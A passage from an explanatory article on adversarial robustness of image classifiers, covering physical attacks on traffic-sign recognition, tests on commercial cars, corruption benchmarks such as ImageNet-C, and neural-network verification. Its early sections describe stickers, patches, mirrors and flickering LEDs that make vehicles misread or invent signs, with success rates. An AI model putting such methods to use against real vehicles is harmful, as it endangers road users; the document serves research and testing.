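In the stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it from a car travelling at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded when the network gave the target label, "Speed Limit 45".

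| Change to the stop sign | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract pattern | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |

The graffiti attack failed in five positions, four of them only 5 feet from the sign. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified a stop sign with abstract stickers as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. The attack also worked on Inception v3, a much larger network, which labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

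But the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as it had when they computed the attack. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers made LISA-CNN output the target label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. A car could also combine many frames before acting, so a frame-by-frame rate is weak evidence of what it would do.

Newer attacks on sign classifiers use light. A survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a test in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h. GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs. Because many cameras record a picture row by row, the flicker produces stripes in the image that people looking at the sign can't see. Other researchers have made reflective patches that affect the classifier only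 when headlights shine on them at night. The attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) is designed to cause particular dangerous errors, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

### A patch that nobody has to overlook

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to hide the change. Their attack replaces part of the picture with a conspicuous printed patch, whose colours can take any value. It optimises one patch $q$ for all scenes:

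$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T,\,l}\Big[\log p_t\big(A(q, x, l, T)\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ transforms the patch with $T$ and places it at location $l$ in picture $x$. Averaging over pictures makes the patch work against different backgrounds, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. It is therefore a universal pattern like those in the earlier experiments, but confined to one area.

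Brown and colleagues trained a "toaster" patch on five ImageNet CNNs together and tested it at each size by pasting it at random positions into 400 pictures. It worked far better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster. In a physical demonstration, VGG16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but switched to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed beside the banana. In a third-party phone app, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

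Their explanation is that a classifier must choose one label for a picture that may contain several objects, so training teaches it to favour whatever stands out most, and a patch can stand out more than any real object. Someone looking at the table would still see a banana, so the attack, unlike one with a very large norm budget, doesn't depend on making the original object unrecognisable. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches, optimised on several networks, so testers can try the attack on a new classifier without computing their own patch.

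### Detectors and depth estimation

An early and widely cited doubt about physical attacks came from tests on an object detector. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the ordinary signs and 29% of those altered with the basic iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. A detector's failure rates don't carry over to classifiers, because a detector has to find objects in a whole scene as well as label them.

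The detector already missed most ordinary signs at that distance, so this is weak evidence of safety. Some FGSM changes, computed against a classifier but tested on YOLO, were more harmful at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also used attacks that made no allowance for distance, and they left open whether an attack could work from most viewpoints. Gupta and Passerone describe later attacks that fooled detectors, including stop signs made with EOT that a detector consistently mistook for other objects.

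Physical patterns can also cause errors in depth estimation, a different task from classification. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkered pattern onto the back of a car, and a two-camera system judged part of the car to be closer than it was. Repeated patterns such as fence stripes can cause the same error by chance, and it occurs in traditional algorithms as well as neural networks.

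### Tests on commercial vehicles

A car's sign-recognition system has to find the sign in a moving scene, and an attacker normally can't inspect its network. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on such a system, but a result from one car doesn't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading brands. They made stickers intended to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs, using three published attacks and two publicly available detectors in place of the cars' own networks. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph in a rooftop car park.

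Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute, 28 never worked. The other two, which both targeted stop signs and involved the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring these attacks between research models.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The car still treated the sign as present. An attacker trying to hide a sign therefore has to succeed every time the car might detect it, while one trying to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If the car has $m$ independent chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds with probability $r$ at each, the overall success rates are

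$$\text{hiding: } r^m, \qquad \text{appearing: } 1-(1-r)^m.$$

With $r = 50\%$ and five chances, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%. Wang and colleagues did a more detailed calculation for a variant of Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers, aimed at a detector they had full access to. The stickers hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average but only 10% at distances of 5 to 10 metres, and Wang and colleagues estimated a 6.6% success rate against a system with memory. The true rate could be higher, because success in one frame is probably related to success in the next.

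Memory can't explain every failed attack on the real cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried, and the only car they fooled had it. Many of the attacks plausibly failed because they transferred poorly from the substitute detectors, so the results don't show that the cars would withstand an attacker who knew their networks.

Attacks that make false signs appear have succeeded much more often. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success in making a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appear on the displays of two commercial vehicles. Each scenario had ten drives, and the testers cleared the system's memory between them. The attack's inventors ran these tests on a sunny afternoon, but the high rate fits Wang and colleagues' prediction that memory makes it easier to create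 a false sign than to hide a real one.

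## Does an adversarial test predict accuracy on corrupted or newly collected images?

An adversarial test predicts accuracy on these images only to a limited extent. Networks that withstand attacks usually withstand random noise and several kinds of blur too, but they often do worse in fog or at low contrast. Among networks with similar clean accuracy, robust accuracy barely helps predict accuracy on newly collected photographs.

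An adversarial test measures the worst case, while most other tests measure an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a corruption such as fog or blur, drawn from a set $C$ about as often as it occurs in the real world. Nobody picks the corruption to suit the network. Suppose a network mislabels one in every thousand noisy copies of each picture. Its average accuracy under noise is 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is zero if the budget is large enough to include those noisy copies.

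### Fifteen corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four are contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image appears in 75 versions. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

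Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruptions. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts the clean error rate from every term. If the clean error rates are 20% and 40%, the relative figure is 150/150, or 100%. The network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but fog adds just as many mistakes to its total.

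Much the same happened to real networks:

| Network | Clean error | Clean error as a share of AlexNet's | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 71% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 63% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 69% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 55% | 76.7% |

Errors on clean images fell faster than errors on corrupted ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 was 76.2% accurate on clean images and 50.9% accurate on average over twelve of the corruption types.

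Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, whereas the public ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tried both versions on an Inception v3 trained on noisy images. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the public files, although people can hardly see the difference between them. ImageNet-C scores may therefore not be comparable if they come from different versions.

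### New photographs

Other benchmarks use unaltered pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build ImageNet's validation set. They took pictures from the same site, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, and had paid online workers check the labels using the original instructions. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

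| Network | Original pictures | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

An obvious suspicion is that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test pictures. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

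$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the drop came from how the old and new pictures were matched. The matching used selection frequency, the share of people who agree that a picture shows its label. When only a few people judge each picture, some pictures score high by luck. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that networks fail on new photographs of the same kind.

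ImageNet-A is much harder, because its makers searched for failures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs from the web and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified while giving the correct class a probability of at most 15%. They then picked clear, unambiguous pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 were included in the final collection of 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. This is also an adversarial search, but it covers existing photographs instead of changes to one photograph.

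A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A and a ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, while ordinary networks usually exceed 90% on normal pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. But the low scores partly reflect which network was used to filter the pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so the collection is hardest for networks like the one used to select it.

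*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, the best network trained without extra data reached 57.8% accuracy.

### Where the benchmarks stand

A corruption fairly tests how a network handles unexpected images only if the training data didn't include it. This was easy to ensure when developers trained on ImageNet alone. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed ones much like those in ImageNet-C. A high score may now mean only that the network was trained on similar corruptions.

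Li and colleagues designed LAION-C, a set of six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 networks, using 16 broad classes. Scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, but LAION-C still produced large differences between networks. The Fréchet inception distance to the LAION pictures was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence that the distortions are new than low scores are, because Li and colleagues had tuned the highest severity so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess.

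They also had 19 people classify the distorted pictures in a laboratory. The best networks matched or beat the best of these people, whereas people had usually won earlier comparisons.

### Do the scores go together?

A more accurate network tends to do better on every test, so a simple correlation between two scores can mislead. Taori and colleagues corrected for this in a study of 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard network's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the original ones, and defined effective robustness as the difference from that prediction:

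$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

The straight line for ImageNetV2 can serve as a rough version of $\beta$. It predicts 64.2% on the new pictures for a network with 76% on the original ones, so a network that scores 66% has an effective robustness of 1.8 points. A network with 60% on the original pictures and 47% on the new ones also beats its prediction, by 0.6 points, but it is a worse choice for classifying new photographs because it is much less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new pictures when a developer adds a particular defence to a network.

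Among networks with some special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more data was the only intervention that helped on several collections of new photographs, and the gain was small. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

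Croce and colleagues found that, among the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy also did better on corrupted pictures (CIFAR-10-C), on a newly collected test set (CIFAR-10.1) and on pictures from another source (CINIC-10). This and the earlier result can both be true, because the networks with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy as well, and the analysis did not separate the two. A developer choosing from the leaderboard may well find that the higher-ranked network is better on new pictures, but they could have predicted that from its clean accuracy.

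Two exceptions in the study by Taori and colleagues favour adversarial training. The first is a test on neighbouring video frames, which look almost identical to people. Networks are scored on the worst frame near each chosen one, so the test resembles an adversarial one in which the changes come from the video. Adversarially trained networks beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ones on the two collections, because their clean accuracy was lower.

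On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above its predicted accuracy and 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without the defence. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also reports that artificial changes to the training pictures improved accuracy on ImageNet-R and on photographs with real blur, so synthetic tests have some relevance to natural images. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.7%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50.

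### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

An average over corruptions can hide large gains and losses on individual ones. Yin and colleagues compared four ways of training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian network trained on images with added noise, and the AutoAugment network trained on images altered by a variety of transformations. Each number is an average over the five corruption severities.

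| Test | Ordinary | Gaussian | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
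| mCE, with the ordinary network as baseline | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

The adversarially trained network has a higher average accuracy than the ordinary one but a worse mean corruption error (mCE), so a developer could pick either as the more robust one, depending on the measure. The mCE divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the baseline's, which gives extra weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. On brightness, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which counts as 255%, while the large improvement on glass blur only brings that corruption's figure down to 46%.

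Yin and colleagues explain the pattern of gains and losses with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, like the shading of a sky, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast mainly affect low ones.

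They then measured which frequencies each network depends on by adding a single wave of fixed ℓ2 norm to CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time, and recording the error rate. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian and adversarial training made the networks far more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the lowest. On images with random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. Both kinds of training seem to make a network rely on low frequencies, which fog and low contrast disturb.

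The frequency account works better for noise and blur than for fog. It implies that training on low-frequency noise should help in fog, but when Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same frequency content as the fog corruption, accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because images contain little there, but still needs the low ones. The pattern may also differ in other settings, since Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

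The analysis also helps explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence. Compression removes high frequencies, and the changes PGD makes to images to fool an ordinary network contain more of them than natural images do. But the ordinary network is also vulnerable at most lower frequencies, so an attacker can use those instead. Against the adversarially trained network, PGD's changes were already mostly low-frequency.

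### From noise to the nearest error

The gains on noise have a geometric explanation. Suppose the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones is flat, and lies at an ℓ2 distance $d$ from a picture. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Most of that noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. The part that points straight at the boundary is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. The label changes when this number exceeds $d$, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives the formula used by Ford and colleagues:

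$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The linear three-pixel classifier has a flat boundary at a distance of 0.131, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes its label with probability $\Phi(-1.31)$, or 9.5%. A tester could work out the distance from that error rate without computing a gradient.

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.23. The noise is much longer, typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, which is about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 on a 224 × 224 colour picture. So a network can get 99% of heavily noisy copies right and still have an adversarial example 24 times closer to the original image than those copies on CIFAR-10, or 167 times closer on ImageNet.

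Reducing the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |

For CIFAR-10, RobustBench allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5. A network with a flat decision boundary could withstand all of these only if it misclassified no more than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of an image.

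Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same picture found a different wrong label at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

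A second result holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ (below one half) of the noisy copies of a picture, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The distance reaches this maximum when the boundary is flat. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the original picture has an adversarial example nearby.

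These results weaken the claim that adversarial examples are caused by some strange feature of neural networks. Given how often ordinary networks misclassify noisy images, a flat decision boundary would already put errors about as close as attacks find them. Random noise can rarely cause an error even when a tiny deliberate change would, because the input has so many dimensions.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task whose correct labels they knew exactly. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between classes, where people also have difficulty. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest lay near the true boundary. Adversarial errors therefore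 seem closely related to errors in noise, but not to the mistakes a network makes on clean images.

The flat-boundary assumption is weakest for networks trained to resist attacks. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the nearest errors PGD found were further away than the formula predicts. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues departs more sharply from the formula, because it became more resistant to small attacks but no more resistant to noise. A tester therefore can't convert a noise score into a robust accuracy for these networks.

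Gaussian noise is still useful for quickly checking a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked their gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A new defence that also fails to improve it is suspect. The check requires no gradients or tuning, but a good result doesn't prove that the defence works.

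### Choosing a test

If someone might deliberately alter the images a network classifies, the network needs an adversarial test. Errors under mild random noise are enough to reject it for that use, but even millions of correct answers under noise are not enough to approve it.

For a camera that has to work in bad weather, the score for that weather is a better guide than mCE or robust accuracy. Adversarial training would have been a poor choice for fog on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy by 17 points. If the network was trained on web images, the score measures how well it handles fog but not how well it would handle a new kind of corruption, which LAION-C comes closer to testing.

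For new photographs from a familiar source, accuracy on the old test set is a good guide to which network will do best, but not to how accurate it will be. To measure that, the developer has to collect and label some of the new photographs. A collection filtered like ImageNet-A is useful for finding unexpected kinds of mistakes, but accuracy on it doesn't estimate everyday accuracy, because the filter removed the easy pictures.

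## How does adversarial testing compare with mathematical proof and with coverage testing?

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters an image's label, gives a lower bound because it can fail on images that are robust. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 images keep their correct label under attack, and that a verifier proves 450 of those robust. True robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, and nobody knows which of the other 150 images have an adversarial example. The gap can be less than one percentage point on networks trained to be easy to verify, but on adversarially trained networks it can include almost every image that survived the attack.

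Coverage testing comes from software engineering. It measures how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of test images exercises. This measurement gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### How a verifier bounds the score

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. From the range of values that the budget allows for each pixel, it calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. For the linear three-pixel classifier, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a score of 0.3, the lowest score that a change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel can produce is $0.3 - 3.5\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.08$ this is 0.02, which is still positive, so one calculation shows, without any search, that no change of that size can flip the label.

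Interval bounds are exact for this classifier because it has only one layer. To see how they become loose, add a hidden unit:

$$s = 2a - b + 0.5c - 0.6 - \max(0,\; a + b - 0.9).$$

At the original image, $a + b - 0.9$ is zero, so the score is still 0.3. With a budget of 0.08, the linear part can fall to 0.02 and the hidden unit can rise to 0.16. Interval arithmetic treats these extremes as if they could happen together, so it subtracts 0.16 from 0.02 and gets −0.14, which doesn't prove that the score stays positive. The true minimum is still 0.02. The linear part is lowest when $a$ falls and $b$ rises, which leaves their sum unchanged and the hidden unit at zero, while the hidden unit reaches 0.16 only if both rise.

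In a deep network, the same error occurs at every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

Linear relaxation loses less information because it keeps each bound as a formula in the pixel values. Let $u = a + b - 0.9$, which lies between −0.16 and 0.16. Over that range, $\max(0, u)$ never rises above the straight line $0.5u + 0.08$. Substituting the line for the hidden unit gives

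$$s \ge 0.22 + 1.5(a - 0.5) - 1.5(b - 0.4) + 0.5(c - 0.6),$$

whose lowest value is 0.22 − 0.28 = −0.06. This is closer to the truth but still not a proof.

Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If $u$ is negative or zero, the hidden unit is zero and the score is the original linear one, whose minimum is 0.02. If $u$ is positive, the hidden unit equals $u$, and the score is $0.3 + (a - 0.5) - 2(b - 0.4) + 0.5(c - 0.6)$, whose minimum is also 0.02. The score is positive in both cases, so the label can't change.

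A hidden unit that could be either on or off gives a verifier two cases to check, and 30 such units can give it more than a billion. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), De Palma notes that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. Verification also takes longer in deeper networks because wider ranges leave more of these undecided units, and the verifier may have to split on any of them.

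The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The α refers to the slopes of the lines that bound a hidden unit's output from below when the unit could be on or off. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so the program adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. The β refers to extra variables that carry the conditions from each split, such as $u \ge 0$, into the bound calculation. For small networks, the program can also pass the problem to an exact solver.

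### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

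The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94%. That overall rate is a poor guide to its performance on image classifiers, because nearly a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. The next table shows its results on image classifiers, where a solved case is either a proof or a counterexample. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64 × 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes.

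| Networks | Weights | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CNNs trained for verification | – | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Binary CNNs, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

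The shares are a poor measure of how robust each network is, because the people who proposed the problems chose the cases. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that a basic linear relaxation could prove robust, and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest. Proving 18 cases for a network as large as VGG-16 does not show that it is robust at the usual budgets, where attacks fool it almost every time. The VGG-16 cases ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole picture.

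The entry SuperSimple runs the PGD attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting into cases, which helps to separate what attack contributes from what proof contributes. It found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN, and 35 on TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN found 38. But it proved none of the cases in either set. On problems like these, an ordinary attack finds almost all the failures that any method can find, and methods that need more computation are required to settle the other images.

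PGD did much worse on SoundnessBench, a set of problems with planted counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Testers can use these counterexamples to check an attack, as they do with planted adversarial examples, and also to expose a verifier that claims a false proof.

Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer partly attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one, on SoundnessBench. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers say a longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that others can verify.

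A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision transformer cases, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The people who proposed the transformer cases had already removed nearly all those with known adversarial examples, which left little that could expose a false proof. ACT may be right, but its result needs independent confirmation.

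Even a correct proof may not describe the network exactly as it runs. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If the proven minimum of a score is extremely close to zero, rounding could in principle still change the label.

### Attacked and certified accuracy on the same network

Certified accuracy is most informative when compared with the result of an attack on the same network. De Palma compared adversarially trained CNNs with CNNs of the same seven-layer design that he trained for verification. The last row of the table shows an older five-layer CNN from RobustBench, also trained for verification.

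| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | Clean | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Trained for verification | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Trained for verification | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| RobustBench's five-layer CNN | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

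The 0.0% for the adversarially trained network means that De Palma's verifier did not prove robustness for any image within the limit of 600 seconds per image. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 42%. For the five-layer CNN, the range is only 0.4 percentage points wide, or 40 of the 10,000 test images.

The narrow gaps at 8/255 also mean that, on these networks, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most about one image in a hundred. The same limit may not hold for the adversarially trained networks, where no proof is available to check the attack. Training for verification keeps the bounds tight, and may also make a network easier to attack effectively.

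De Palma certified only the first 500 test images of each collection because verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so long. A sample this small can be misleading. His TinyImageNet network has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on those 500 images but an accuracy of 32.30% under AutoAttack on the full test set. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack when both are measured on the same images. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 27.88% for his method on the full test set.

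A proof and an attack can also rank networks differently. Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with their own method, AD-CERT, and with De Palma's, CC-Dist, using the same setup and a budget of 2/255. The CC-Dist network had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%), but the AD-CERT network had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%). Either network could be more robust, because the certified figures show only that current tools can prove more of the AD-CERT network's robustness.

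### Training for verification

A developer can make a network easier to verify by using interval bounds in the training loss. The training program computes the lowest logit the bounds allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for every other class, then applies cross-entropy to these values. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Lowering it pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

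Tighter linear bounds would seem a better choice, but networks trained with them usually do worse. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier research attributes this to discontinuities that make the tighter loss harder to minimise. Interval bounds alone have the opposite fault of restricting the network too much, which costs clean accuracy. Most of the best recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of training. The method called MTL-IBP minimises

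$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on images found by PGD, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and $w$ sets the balance. AD-CERT replaces the attack term. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a second network to give the same probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones. The interval term stays the same.

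These are the highest certified accuracies in the results from Ladner and colleagues and Melis and colleagues, along with training on interval bounds alone:

| Test | Training method or design | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
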